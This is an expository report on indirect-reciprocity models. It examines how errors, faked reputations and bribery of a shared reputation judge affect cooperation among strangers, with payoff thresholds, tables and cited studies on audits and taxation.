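# Corrupt, biased and manipulated reputation judges and the collapse of cooperation

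## Why does cooperation among strangers benefit from a shared judge?

A reputation system gathers reports of how people have behaved and turns them into a standing that others can check before dealing with them. The auction site eBay runs one of the earliest on the internet. After a sale, the buyer and seller can rate each other, and eBay turns the ratings into a score that strangers rely on. Harvard Magazine described the problem this solved, which was that sellers in a new market had no track record and few could build one through advertising. In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser analyzed a large set of eBay data from 1999. They found that users left feedback more than half the time, even though they could have left it to others, and that a trader's profile predicted later performance.

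Credit bureaus do a similar job for lenders. *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* (Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin, 2021) gives both as modern examples of something traders had before there were states. In each case, a whole population takes its view of who is in good standing from one source. This report calls that source the shared judge, which can be a person, a committee or an AI system.

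Relying on one judge also means that everyone suffers when the judge goes wrong. The judge may take bribes for good verdicts, or be biased against a group and mark its members down for conduct that would pass in anyone else. The people being judged may also game the system by learning what earns a good verdict and doing that instead of behaving well. What the judge contributes when it works properly affects how large each failure must be before cooperation breaks down across the population, and when a failure leaves cooperation intact but treats some people unjustly.

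### How a good name makes helping pay

The usual model is the donation game, in which one stranger, the donor, may pay a cost c to give another, the recipient, a larger benefit b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c is 5. After one turn in each role, each person nets 4 if everyone helps and nothing if no one does. But a donor always saves the cost by refusing, and the recipient cannot retaliate if the two never meet again.

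Radzvilavicius and colleagues allow three strategies: unconditional cooperators help everyone, defectors help no one, and discriminators help only people in good standing. People in the model copy whoever is doing well rather than working out the best strategy. In the simulations, a random person i compares payoffs with another random person j and adopts j's strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−w(Πⱼ − Πᵢ))), where Π is average payoff and w sets how strongly payoffs matter. If their payoffs are equal, i copies j with probability 1/2, and a large gap in j's favour makes copying nearly certain. An initially rare strategy that earns more than the common one therefore spreads, which game theorists call invasion. Cooperation is stable against defectors if a few defectors in a population of discriminators earn less than the discriminators do.

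Unconditional cooperators fail that test because defectors receive the same help without giving any. Discriminators can pass it through indirect reciprocity, in which people who help others later receive help from third parties who saw or heard about it. People behave somewhat like this. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* cites many experiments in which people help those who help others.

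Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) calculated in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* that a good name is worth exactly one extra benefit b in a population of discriminators whose judge looks only at what the donor did and at the recipient's standing. This is because each person is equally likely to be donor or recipient in each round, and a verdict lasts until that person next acts as donor. On average, the person is a recipient once in between, and receives b if in good standing and nothing if in bad standing.

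A donor who helps someone in good standing gives up c now and gets b back later. Since b is larger than c, the donor gains overall, provided that helping reliably earns a good verdict and refusing reliably earns a bad one.

### Four rules for judging a donor

In this literature, a social norm is the rule that assigns a donor a new reputation based on the donor's action and the recipient's reputation. Theorists mostly work with four of these norms.

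| What the donor did | Stern Judging | Simple Standing | Image Scoring | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone in good standing | good | good | good | good |
| Refused someone in good standing | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped someone in bad standing | bad | good | good | bad |
| Refused someone in bad standing | good | good | bad | bad |

The norms differ only in how they judge donors who meet recipients in bad standing. Which norm a real judge applies, whether the judge is a person or a language model, is an empirical question. Image Scoring is the simplest because it ignores the recipient's standing. A discriminator has to refuse people in bad standing, and under Image Scoring the discriminator loses good standing by refusing. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (Uchida and Sasaki, 2013) describes how this spreads: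 someone who refuses a bad person becomes bad, whoever then refuses that person becomes bad too, and eventually everybody is bad. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* recounts how later theorists showed that cooperation under Image Scoring does not hold once people sometimes fail to give help they meant to give. Under Shunning, a donor who meets a bad person loses good standing whether or not they help.

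Under Stern Judging, exactly one action in each encounter earns a good verdict, and discriminators already take it. This match between conduct and standard seems to matter a great deal. In *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) evaluated all 1,048,576 pairings of a strategy with a norm in a large family, always with one observer whose verdicts the whole population shares. A distinct cluster of 1,024 pairings was both highly stable and highly cooperative. In each of these, the strategy is discriminating, and the norm gives good standing to exactly those who act as the strategy prescribes, so long as their partners follow it too. The cluster includes discriminators under Stern Judging.

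Under Simple Standing, a donor who helps everyone looks just as good as a discriminator. The difference between Simple Standing and Stern Judging shows up mainly in games other than the donation game. In the donation game, Glynatsi and colleagues find that both norms need exactly the same benefit-to-cost ratio, though deviating lowers a player's payoff more under Stern Judging.

### What goes wrong when everyone judges alone

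All of this assumes that people agree on who is in good standing. Under public assessment they do, because they all consult the same verdicts. When assessment is private, each person watches the others and forms their own opinion, and Stern Judging, which is so effective in the public case, fails completely.

Suppose Ana must decide whether to help Ben, and Carl is watching. All three follow Stern Judging, and Ana acts correctly by her own lights every time. Four things can happen:

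- Ana and Carl both think well of Ben. Ana helps, and Carl marks her good.
- Both think badly of Ben. Ana refuses, and Carl marks her good.
- Ana thinks badly of Ben but Carl thinks well of him. Ana refuses, and Carl, who sees a decent man turned away, marks her bad.
- Ana thinks well of Ben but Carl thinks badly of him. Ana helps, and Carl marks her bad for helping a wrongdoer.

Carl's verdict on Ana therefore depends on whether they agree about Ben, and hardly at all on her willingness to help decent people.

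A second observer, Dina, watches the same encounter but holds the opposite view of Ben from Carl's. Whatever Ana does, one of them approves and the other condemns. They now disagree about Ana as well as Ben, so they will also disagree about the next person who deals with her. Uchida and Sasaki attribute the collapse of cooperation to the fact that Stern Judging has no way to repair a mismatch between two observers.

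Meanwhile, new mistakes keep creating disagreements. Suppose everyone sees every encounter, and each observer independently gets the verdict wrong 2% of the time. The chance that exactly one of two observers errs is 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or about 3.9%. That error makes the two disagree about the donor if they agreed about the recipient, and agree about the donor if they didn't. If p is this 3.9% chance and D is the share of people about whom two observers disagree, then after everyone has acted once, D becomes D(1 − p) + (1 − D)p. D rises whenever it is below one half and settles at one half, where two observers' opinions match no more often than two coin tosses.

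Uchida and Sasaki proved the corresponding result for reputations in a very large population. The chance that one person thinks well of another goes to exactly 1/2 unless everyone sees everything and never misjudges it. They also simulated 100 people who all began in good standing, with 99% of the population seeing each encounter and a 1% error rate. After 50 encounters, almost everyone still held the same opinion of any given person. After 5,000, or about 50 turns as donor per person, opinions were in complete disorder. So no level of error is safe under private Stern Judging, because a lower error rate only slows the decay.

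A defector refuses everybody. Observers who think well of the recipient condemn the refusal and those who think badly of the recipient approve, so defectors also have an average reputation of 1/2. Kessinger and Plotkin (2024) point out in *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* that this average is then the same for every strategy. Discriminators receive help half the time and give it half the time, which earns them (b − c)/2, or 2 units when b = 5 and c = 1. A rare defector receives help half the time and gives none, which earns b/2, or 2.5 units. People copy the defectors and stop helping, and the average payoff falls to zero. Raising the benefit b does not prevent this, because the defector's lead is always c/2.

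*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports this result in simulated populations of 50, with b/c = 5, a 5% chance of misperceiving an action and a 90% chance of seeing it at all. When discriminators using Stern Judging competed with unconditional cooperators and defectors, defectors made up 100.0% of the population over the long run. When the discriminators used Simple Standing instead, defectors made up 99.4%. The best result came from Consistent Standing, a variant under which two people in bad standing are supposed to help each other. Its followers made up 89.1% of the population, but even when they were common, the cooperation rate rarely passed 65%.

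Simple Standing may work better than the simulations suggest. In *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment*, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki (2023) showed mathematically that it can keep cooperation stable under private assessment, while errors accumulate under Stern Judging until cooperation collapses. The simulations probably differ partly because a norm can be hard to dislodge once it is common and still almost never become common. Under Simple Standing, a defector who refuses to help another defector earns a good reputation, and in the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, once everybody defected, no other strategy had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking over.

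People can also reduce disagreement without a judge. They can gossip until their opinions converge, or an observer can assess Ana by what she thinks of Ben, not by what the observer thinks of him. Radzvilavicius and colleagues grant that this empathy restores a good deal of cooperation, but point out that it takes effort and encourages lying, because a donor who doesn't want to give can always claim to think badly of the recipient.

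### What one broadcast verdict changes

With a shared judge, Ana, Carl and Dina all rely on the same verdict on Ben, so the two cases in which Ana and Carl disagree cannot arise. A discriminator who refuses to cooperate with someone in bad standing can count on everyone else to see the refusal as justified.

The judge still makes mistakes, but they no longer multiply or cause conflict. If the judge wrongly marks Ben as bad, Ana refuses to help him and keeps her good reputation, because the judge assesses her by the same verdict she acted on. Ben goes without help until his next turn as donor, when he can regain his good standing by doing the right thing.

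Kessinger and Plotkin give the figures for a single judge under Stern Judging. If the judge errs 2% of the time, discriminators are in good standing 98% of the time. A lone defector is in good standing about 3.9% of the time, either because the judge errs or because the defector happened to refuse someone the judge had wrongly marked bad. With a benefit of b = 5 and a cost of c = 1, discriminators earn 3.92 and the defector earns about 0.2, compared with 2 and 2.5 under private assessment. Cooperation is stable against defectors at any benefit-to-cost ratio above roughly 1.04.

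Radzvilavicius and colleagues compared private judgment with a committee of two that broadcast its verdicts to everyone, under all four norms. They set b = 5 and c = 1, with a 2% chance that intended help fails and a 2% chance that an observer misjudges. They tracked the shares of cooperators, defectors and discriminators using the replicator equation, in which a strategy grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

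Only Simple Standing supported any stable cooperation under private assessment, whereas all four norms could support it under public assessment. Image Scoring and Shunning did so only when the committee was lenient, broadcasting "good" if either member thought so. With the single judge of the classic models, those two norms generally cannot lift cooperation above 50%. In simulations of populations of 50, averaged over 2,500 runs, every norm likewise had some committee that produced far more cooperation than private assessment did.

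A shared judge can sustain cooperation but cannot be relied on to start it. Even with public verdicts, a population of only defectors generally stays that way, because a lone discriminator finds nobody to return its help. Public assessment does open up a range of starting mixes from which discriminators take over. Doubling b/c to 10 widened that range where one existed but did not create one where there was none.

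### Agreement is not accuracy

The judge in these models is honest. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* describes the classic framework as having a central authority that observes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations accordingly. This authority takes no bribes and favours no one, and its only fault is random error, which affects everyone alike. Radzvilavicius and colleagues say that their analysis neglects corruption, and they raise the concern that a committee member might sell a good verdict. The models also simplify the public. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* notes that they usually give everyone the same fixed norm, although experiments find that people's norms vary.

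Cooperation requires reputations that people agree on and that are accurate, according to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*. A shared judge automatically produces agreement but does not by itself make reputations accurate, so the judge's honesty matters. In eBay's early years, for example, every user saw the same score for a trader, yet Resnick and Zeckhauser found that feedback was almost always positive, well beyond what they thought reasonable, and that eBay's net score was far from the best available predictor of how a trader would perform.

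In the extreme case, a judge tosses a coin for each person and broadcasts the result. Everyone then agrees on who is in good standing, but the agreement does not help cooperation. Discriminators and defectors are each in good standing half the time, so they earn 2 and 2.5 units, as they did under private Stern Judging, and defectors take over.

Now suppose a judge is accurate about everyone except Ben, whom the judge always marks bad. Everyone refuses to help Ben, and they stay in good standing when they do. In a large population, the rest go on helping each other as before. Ben can do nothing to recover his good standing, and nobody else has a reason to notice that anything is wrong.

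## How wrong can a shared judge be before cooperation fails?

Cooperation is easy to sustain when the judge is right 98% of the time, but impossible when the judge tosses a coin. Somewhere between these two levels of accuracy, defectors start to earn more than discriminators. That point depends on the false condemnation rate, u, which is the probability that the judge marks right conduct as bad, and the false clearance rate, v, which is the probability that the judge marks wrong conduct as good.

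### The incentive to help

Suppose a donor meets someone in good standing under Stern Judging. If the donor helps, the judge marks the donor good with probability 1 − u. If the donor refuses, the judge should condemn the refusal but mistakenly clears it with probability v. Helping therefore raises the donor's chance of a good verdict by 1 − u − v, which is the judge's discriminating power. Since a good name is worth one extra benefit b, helping pays when b(1 − u − v) is larger than c, or equivalently when

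b/c > 1/(1 − u − v).

Comparing total payoffs gives the same answer. In a population of discriminators, everyone acts rightly, so the share in good standing, G, is 1 − u, and each person earns (b − c)G. A lone defector refuses everyone. The judge approves a refusal with probability v if the recipient is in good standing, which makes the refusal wrong, and with probability 1 − u if the recipient is in bad standing, which makes it right. The defector's chance of a good verdict is therefore Gv + (1 − G)(1 − u), which simplifies to (1 − u)(u + v), and the defector earns b times that. Discriminators earn more when b − c > b(u + v), which rearranges to the condition above.

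Kessinger and Plotkin use one error rate for both kinds of mistake. Setting u = v in the condition gives 1/(1 − 2u), which equals their published threshold of 1 + 2u/(1 − 2u). The two-rate version is this report's extension of their result, although it also follows from a stability theorem that Glynatsi and colleagues proved for a much larger family of norms. The two-rate version assumes that the population is large and well-mixed, so anyone is equally likely to meet anyone else, that there are only two reputations, and that defectors are still rare.

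| False condemnation (u) | False clearance (v) | Discriminating power | b/c must exceed | Encounters that end in help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.96 | 1.04 | 98% |
| 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 2 | 100% |
| 25% | 25% | 0.50 | 2 | 75% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.50 | 2 | 50% |
| 40% | 40% | 0.20 | 5 | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | no ratio is enough | none in the long run |

At b/c = 5, cooperation resists defectors even if the judge gets 39% of verdicts wrong in each direction. But at that error rate, 39% of the people who did the right thing are in bad standing at any moment and receive no help.

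Clearing wrongdoers and condemning the innocent weaken the incentive to cooperate equally, but condemning the innocent does much more harm to the people judged. Cooperation requires the same b/c under a judge who clears half of all wrongdoers but never condemns the innocent as under one who condemns half of the innocent but never clears a wrongdoer. Everyone gets help under the lenient judge, while only half do under the harsh one. However, if the judge never condemns the innocent, nobody in a population of discriminators is in bad standing, so unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as discriminators. Unconditional cooperators could then become common by chance, and defectors do well among them.

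Several modest faults together also do little harm. For Stern Judging, Glynatsi and colleagues give the threshold that b/c must exceed as 1/[(1 − ε)(1 − e)(1 − 2μ)], where μ is the probability that the judge errs at random, e is the probability that intended help fails, and ε is the probability that the judge mistakes a refusal for help. With μ = 2%, e = 5% and ε = 10%, the threshold is only about 1.22.

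Cooperation also depends on how long a verdict lasts. *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006) describes the norm as combining harsh punishment with prompt forgiveness, but a judge could forgive more slowly. When errors are rare, Glynatsi and colleagues find that a good name is worth b divided by the probability that someone in bad standing recovers after helping a good person. If the judge restores such people only half the time, a good name is worth 2b. This fits the finding in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) that norms which correct errors quickly need higher benefits to be stable. A judge who is slow to forgive can therefore sustain cooperation with a weaker incentive elsewhere, but if recovery succeeds only half the time, anyone wrongly condemned waits about two turns as donor for a good name instead of one.

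### Good verdicts for people who never help

These errors are accidents that can happen to anyone. Some people may instead be able to get good verdicts without earning them, by bribing the judge, forging a record or telling the judge what the judge wants to hear. Suppose a faker is a defector who gets a good verdict with probability g whatever they do, and who loses m in payoff each round for this, where a round is one turn as donor and one as recipient.

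Among discriminators, a faker earns bg − m, while the discriminators earn (b − c)G. Fakers therefore invade when

bg − m > (b − c)G.

With b = 5, c = 1 and G = 0.98, discriminators earn 3.92. A free trick beats that only if it works more than 78.4% of the time, far above the rate of about 3.9% at which an ordinary defector gets a good verdict. A trick that always works has to cost less than 1.08.

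A perfect trick is worth 1.08 to a faker, more than the cost of 1 for helping, because it also protects the faker from the judge's mistakes. The faker saves 0.98 by never donating, since discriminators donate in 98% of their turns. The other 0.10 comes from avoiding those mistakes, which deprive an honest person of a benefit of 5 in 2% of rounds. An inaccurate judge therefore makes a fake reputation more attractive. If the judge falsely condemned 20% of right conduct, a perfect trick would be worthwhile at any cost below 1.80, and one that cost nothing would need to work only 64% of the time. Likewise, Kessinger and Plotkin note that bribery is most tempting when good conduct does not reliably earn a good reputation.

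Lower stakes help fakers who have an unreliable trick. With b = 2, discriminators earn only 0.98, so a free trick need work only 49% of the time to match them. Increasing b raises this threshold, but never above G, so a free trick that gives defectors at least as good a reputation as honest people succeeds however valuable cooperation is. If the trick always works but has a fixed cost, increasing b helps fakers, because each of the judge's mistakes then reduces honest people's earnings by more. At b = 50, faking is worthwhile at any cost up to 1.98.

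McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, reached a condition of the same form in a model without a judge. Pairs of players meet repeatedly, and conditional cooperators try to help only those who help, but they mistakenly help honest defectors in a share s of encounters. Deceivers also defect, but they hide it, which lowers their payoff by d and fools a conditional cooperator with probability q. They therefore get help in a share q + s − qs of encounters and invade when b(q + s − qs) − d > b − c. With b = 1.5, c = 0.5 and s = 0.2, deception destroyed cooperation when it worked 80% of the time but could not invade when it worked 50% of the time.

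### From the first faker to collapse

Once fakers have invaded, the outcome depends on whether they keep their payoff advantage as they spread. Extending Kessinger and Plotkin's payoff formulas to include fakers shows whether they do.

Suppose again that b = 5 and c = 1, with a judge that makes 2% errors and a trick that always works and costs 0.5. Let x be the share of fakers, with discriminators making up the rest. Fakers never donate, while discriminators help nearly everyone because nearly everyone is in good standing. About 1 − x of encounters therefore end in help, so cooperation falls by about half when half the population are fakers.

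Fakers keep spreading even as discriminators, the people they exploit, become scarce. Fakers then receive less, but discriminators' receipts fall by almost exactly as much, and discriminators also keep helping fakers at a loss to themselves. A faker's lead over a discriminator starts at 0.58 per round and is still about 0.50 when hardly any discriminators remain. The share of people in good standing rises from 98% towards 100% as cooperation disappears, so someone who looked only at reputations would not notice the collapse.

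Ordinary defectors eventually replace the fakers. A good name brings in help only from discriminators, and once they fall to about 10% of the population, that help is worth less than the 0.5 a good name costs. Defectors who pay nothing then earn more than fakers, and people copy them. When no discriminators are left, a good name is worth nothing, so nobody pays to cheat the judge. McNally and Jackson found the same sequence, in which deceivers replace conditional cooperators and honest defectors then replace the deceivers.

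Repairing the judge works only if it happens early enough. After that, the population stops helping even if the judge is completely reformed. Suppose someone blocks the trick, so that fakers become ordinary defectors with the reputations they deserve. Kessinger and Plotkin's formulas imply that discriminators out-earn ordinary defectors only while discriminators make up more than c/[b(1 − u − v)] of the population. With b/c = 5 and 2% errors, this threshold is about 21%, so the repair has to come before fakers reach about 79%. With b/c = 2, the threshold is about 52%, so the repair has to come before fakers reach about 48%.

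*The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016) finds a tipping point of this kind under Stern Judging, Simple Standing, Image Scoring and Shunning. It also describes an exception, Staying, a norm under which a donor's reputation doesn't change when they meet someone in bad standing. If the judge makes few enough errors, discriminators using Staying can take over a population of defectors even from a very small initial share.

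The invasion threshold applies only to fakers who start out rare, and a larger group can still push cooperation past a tipping point. With b = 5 and c = 1, a free trick that works 60% of the time cannot spread from a few users. But if something else led just over 60% of the population to adopt it at once, fakers would out-earn discriminators and cooperation would collapse.

Collapse can also stop halfway if deception becomes less effective as more people use it. McNally and Jackson considered deception that almost always works when it is rare and almost never works when everybody tries it. Conditional cooperators and deceivers can then coexist. With the payoffs above and a deception cost of 0.1, their equations give an even split between the two, in which everyone earns 0.35 per round instead of the 1 they would earn if all cooperated. A shared judge who learned to recognise common tricks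 might hold a population at a similar point.

McNally and Jackson looked for signs of this coexistence in 24 primate species. Observers had reported more deception in species with more forms of cooperation, even after controlling for brain size and how much researchers had studied each species. This evidence is suggestive at best, because almost all the records of deception are anecdotes.

### Why random error does less damage

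A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether cooperation is safe. At b/c = 5, cooperation can survive a judge who gets 39% of verdicts wrong at random. But it collapses under a judge who gets at most 1% wrong, if those errors all come from 1% of the population using a free trick that always fools the judge. These fakers earn about 5 per round, while everyone else earns about 4.

Random errors differ from tricks and bribes because defectors cannot copy them. A defector whom the judge clears by accident does well that round, but anyone who imitates that defector is judged afresh and will probably be condemned. Random error still narrows the payoff gap between discriminators and defectors. People can copy a trick or a bribe, so the number of wrong verdicts grows with the number of people who have copied it. Bias against a group is also systematic, but people cannot join or leave the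 group by imitation, so its effects on cooperation need separate treatment.

A large enough benefit also makes helping worthwhile despite random error, as long as the judge can tell helpers from defectors better than chance. No benefit is large enough if defectors can use a free trick to get better reputations than honest people.

*Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) also distinguishes random mistakes from lies. It starts from the requirement that 1 − 2μ exceed c/b, where μ is the chance of assigning the wrong reputation. This is the threshold above with equal error rates. The paper builds on an earlier model in which people gossiped about one another's reputations, and enough gossip kept opinions aligned despite random mistakes. In the new model, people can lie when they gossip.

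The simulations used populations of 100 in which 80% started out as honest reporters and 80% as discriminators, with benefits from 1 to 5 times the cost. Cooperation counted as surviving if it was still above only 5% after 10,000 generations. It survived in none of the 1,700 runs under Stern Judging and in 96 under Simple Standing. Raising the initial shares of honest reporters and discriminators to 90% increased the Simple Standing count only to 107.

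This is only indirect evidence about a shared judge, because each player kept a private list of reputations, and Stern Judging does badly with private lists even when everyone is honest. The lies persisted because nothing in the model rewarded telling the truth, which is more relevant to a shared judge. Liars did no better than honest reporters, and the final mix of the two looked random. Models that assume an honest shared judge also include no reward for telling the truth.

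## What happens when the judge takes bribes?

The comparison between fakers and discriminators treated m, the cost of a fake reputation, as fixed. But when people fake a reputation by bribing the judge, m is the price the judge charges. That price depends on what the judge could lose by selling a verdict, which depends on the judge's pay and how often someone checks.

Kessinger and Plotkin modelled this in a 2024 preprint, which *PNAS* published in 2025. They ask in the preprint's abstract how often someone must audit the institution, but the published abstract has a better description of the problem, which is how strong the incentives against corruption need to be. Audits are only one of the two things that set the price. The equations below come from the preprint.

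### What people would pay for a judge

Without a shared judge, people who follow Stern Judging end up earning nothing. With G again standing for the share in good standing, an honest judge is therefore worth

T = (b − c)G

to each person, and T is the largest tax anyone would rationally pay. With b = 5, c = 1 and a single judge who errs 2% of the time, T is 3.92. Someone who paid all of it would be no better off than in a population of defectors. Radzvilavicius and colleagues had earlier estimated the maximum as b − cρ, where ρ is the benefit-to-cost ratio at which followers of a shared judge can replace a population of defectors. The two estimates nearly agree when ρ is close to 1.

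The actual tax takes a fraction r of T. A population of N people then raises NrT per round, and the Q members of the institution split it equally, so each earns a salary of

s = NrT/Q.

At r = 10%, each person pays 0.392 and keeps 3.528. A thousand people give a single judge a salary of 392 per round.

People may also evade the tax. In the model, the institution checks each person with probability δ per round and gives any evader it finds a bad reputation. Discriminators then refuse to help the evader, at no cost to themselves. A discriminator who evades saves a fraction r of a round's income, T, but loses a whole round's income with probability δ, so evasion by discriminators cannot spread if δ is greater than r.

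Defectors who also evade the tax are hardly more dangerous than ordinary defectors. For a single judge, b/c must exceed 1 + 2u(1 − δ)/[1 − r − 2u(1 − δ)]. If δ and r are both 10%, their effects cancel out, and the threshold is 1.04, the same as in a population that pays no tax. A moderate tax therefore does very little harm to cooperation as long as the judge is honest.

### The price of a good verdict

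Now suppose someone offers the judge a bribe B for a good verdict. With probability β, an audit catches the judge, who keeps the bribe but loses the job and the salary. Refusing the bribe brings in s. Taking it brings in B plus, with probability 1 − β, the salary. The judge gains by accepting if B + (1 − β)s is greater than s, which simplifies to

B > βs.

With a salary of 392 and an audit rate β of 0.5%, a good verdict costs 1.96. Confiscating the bribe from judges who are caught would raise this price only by a factor of 1/(1 − β), which is close to 1 when audits are rare.

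This calculation counts one round's salary as the whole loss. Kessinger and Plotkin say that looking further ahead would not affect the argument, but that seems right only if a dismissed judge misses a single round's pay. If dismissal is permanent, the judge risks all later salaries too, and the smallest acceptable bribe is β times their combined value. A judge who expects the equivalent of 20 more rounds' pay would demand a bribe 20 times as large. The published thresholds therefore underestimate how well judges with long careers ahead of them would resist bribes.

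Judges may also care about their own reputation. *The social leverage effect* argues that reputation can keep officials honest, and gives examples from societies without a state bureaucracy. Among the Enga of Papua New Guinea, mediators who resolve conflicts in customary courts gain a good reputation. Among the Tsimane of the Amazon, men who mediate more conflicts are named more often as cooperation partners. If a judge would also lose a reputation worth R when exposed, the price of a bribe rises to β(s + R), and for an unpaid village mediator R is the only deterrent.

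### People who bribe every round

The simplest briber in the model never helps anyone, never pays the tax, and buys a good verdict every round, a strategy Kessinger and Plotkin call unconditional bribery. The briber pays βs to each of the Q members, for a total of NβrT, which is Nβ times an honest person's tax of rT.

Whether bribery is profitable depends heavily on Nβ. If Nβ is 1, the bribe costs the same as the tax, and the briber is guaranteed a good name without the cost of helping, so bribery is always profitable. If Nβ is 5, the bribe costs five times as much as the tax, and the briber may do worse than someone who helps and pays the tax.

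Taxpaying discriminators keep (1 − r)(b − c)G, and the briber earns b − Nβr(b − c)G. Discriminators earn more when

(b − c) × G[1 + (Nβ − 1)r] > b.

This means that b/c must exceed 1 + 1/(M − 1) if M is greater than 1, where M = G[1 + (Nβ − 1)r]. If M is 1 or less, no benefit is large enough. The table gives the b/c threshold for a single judge with a 2% error rate.

| Nβ | Tax of 1% of T | Tax of 10% of T | Tax of 30% of T |
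|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no ratio is enough | no ratio is enough | no ratio is enough |
| 2 | no ratio is enough | 13.8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 53 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 2.2 | 1.4 |

At a tax of 10%, no benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) is high enough for cooperation unless Nβ exceeds about 1.20. Just above that point, cooperation requires an enormous b/c. At b/c = 5, it requires Nβ to exceed about 3.8.

A higher tax protects cooperation against these bribers because it raises the salary that the judge would risk by taking a bribe. A judge on a very low salary has little to lose and will accept a small bribe. Each extra unit of tax costs an honest person one unit and a briber Nβ units. At Nβ = 5, raising the tax from 10% to 30% cuts the b/c required for cooperation from 3.7 to 1.9.

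Bribes, like other ways of faking a reputation, are more attractive when the judge is inaccurate. If the judge made errors 20% of the time instead of 2%, the required b/c at Nβ = 5 and a 10% tax would rise from 3.7 to 9.3.

Kessinger and Plotkin interpret Nβ as the rate at which audits catch a corrupt judge relative to the rate at which a person reconsiders their strategy. One of the N people reconsiders each round, so any given person does so with probability 1/N, while audits catch a corrupt judge with probability β. When Nβ is above 1, auditors tend to replace corrupt judges before bribery can spread by imitation, but when it is below 1, bribery spreads first.

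The inequality doesn't depend on that picture, though the picture is helpful. The inequality compares the payoffs of a rare briber and an honest person at one moment, and N appears only because N people fund the salary. If ten people reconsidered their strategies each round instead of one, bribery would spread faster, but the threshold would not change.

It also matters that the whole tax goes to the judge. With 10,000 people, an audit rate of only 0.05% gives Nβ = 5, but the judge would be earning 3,920 per round, about 1,100 times what an ordinary person has left after tax. To make bribery unprofitable at b/c = 5, the price of a verdict has to exceed 1.47. If the judge earned an ordinary income of 3.53 and the rest of the tax paid for premises and record-keeping, an audit would have to catch a corrupt judge in about 42% of rounds. If dismissal cost the judge 100 rounds' pay, catching a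 corrupt judge in 0.42% of rounds would be enough.

### People who bribe only when caught

A more careful evader bribes only after the institution has found out about the unpaid tax, which happens with probability δ. The rest of the time, this conditional briber takes whatever reputation a defector deserves. Let D be an ordinary defector's chance of being in good standing, which is about 3.9% with 2% errors. A conditional briber is in good standing with probability H = (1 − δ)D + δ and pays the bribe in a fraction δ of rounds. Taxpaying discriminators resist this strategy when b/c exceeds

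1 + H/(G[1 + r(δNβ − 1)] − H),

and no ratio is enough if the denominator is zero or negative.

Better detection of tax evaders makes conditional bribers more successful unless bribes are expensive. Being caught prompts the bribe, which wipes out the bad reputation for refusing to help as well as the one for evading tax. With a 10% tax and Nβ = 2, the required b/c is about 1.2 when δ is 10%, 2.1 when δ is 50% and 6.9 when δ is 90%. At δ = 100%, the conditional briber pays every round and the threshold is 13.8 again. More detection hurts conditional bribers only if the bribe costs more than the improvement in reputation is worth. At b/c = 5 and a 10% tax, this happens when Nβ is above about 12.

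I would not conclude from this that a government should stop checking tax returns.

This result depends on the assumption that evaders pay only when the tax check exposes them. A defector who paid whenever any bad verdict was coming would pay in about 96% of rounds even with no tax checks. At Nβ = 5 and a 10% tax, keeping out such a defector would require a b/c of 3.8, almost the same as the 3.7 required for an unconditional briber.

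A higher tax can now help or harm cooperation, because it leaves honest people with less but also raises the price of a bribe that conditional bribers pay only some of the time. It helps when δNβ is above 1 and harms when δNβ is below 1. For example, with δ = 50% and Nβ = 1, raising the tax from 10% to 50% increases the required b/c from 2.3 to 3.4. With Nβ = 5, the same tax increase lowers the required b/c from 1.9 to 1.4.

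### How bribes get cheaper

If the institution's members share a fixed pool of tax, bribing all of them costs the same however many there are. With more members, each earns a smaller salary and accepts a smaller bribe, so buying all Q members costs Q × βs = NβrT.

A briber may not need to buy every member. The institution broadcasts a good verdict when at least q of its Q members approve, yet Kessinger and Plotkin charge the briber for all Q. This report's own correction charges only for the q votes needed, which is a fraction q/Q of that amount. Consider five members who each err 2% of the time, with Nβ = 5 and a 10% tax. If three votes are enough, b/c has to exceed 6.0, compared with 3.5 when the briber pays for all five. If one vote is enough, no ratio is high enough. If all five votes are required, the threshold is 4.8, because a single member's mistake then condemns an honest person.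 A single judge has a threshold of 3.7, which is lower than that of any of these committees when the briber buys only the votes needed.

Lenient committees are the most vulnerable to bribery. Image Scoring and Shunning depend on a lenient committee of two, which halves the price of a bribe because the briber needs only one vote.

The price of a bribe can also fall as bribery spreads. The thresholds above apply to a lone briber, who has to compensate the judge for the whole risk of being caught. If an audit is as likely to catch a judge who took one bribe as one who took ten, later bribes in a round add no risk, and several bribers can split the price. At b/c = 5, Nβ = 5 and a 10% tax, a lone briber pays 1.96 and earns 3.04, less than the 3.53 an honest taxpayer keeps. Two bribers pay 0.98 each and earn 4.02. An audit rate that deters one briber can therefore fail to deter two. This problem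 goes away if each bribe leaves its own evidence, so that taking ten bribes is about ten times as risky as taking one.

Even then, bribers reduce the judge's salary by not paying tax. Extending the model's payoff formulas to a population with many bribers gives a tipping point. With the same numbers, and each briber paying for a separate risk, honest taxpayers earn more than bribers as long as bribers make up less than about 26% of the population. Above that share, the salary is so low that bribers earn more, and cooperation heads for the collapse described earlier. There would be no tipping point at these values if the salary came from a fund that bribers could not drain.

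### Groups with their own consensus

People can rationally pay a tax as high as T only because they would earn nothing without the judge. Small groups can often agree on reputations by themselves, through gossip or a local elder, so they have less to gain from a central judge and will pay less for one.

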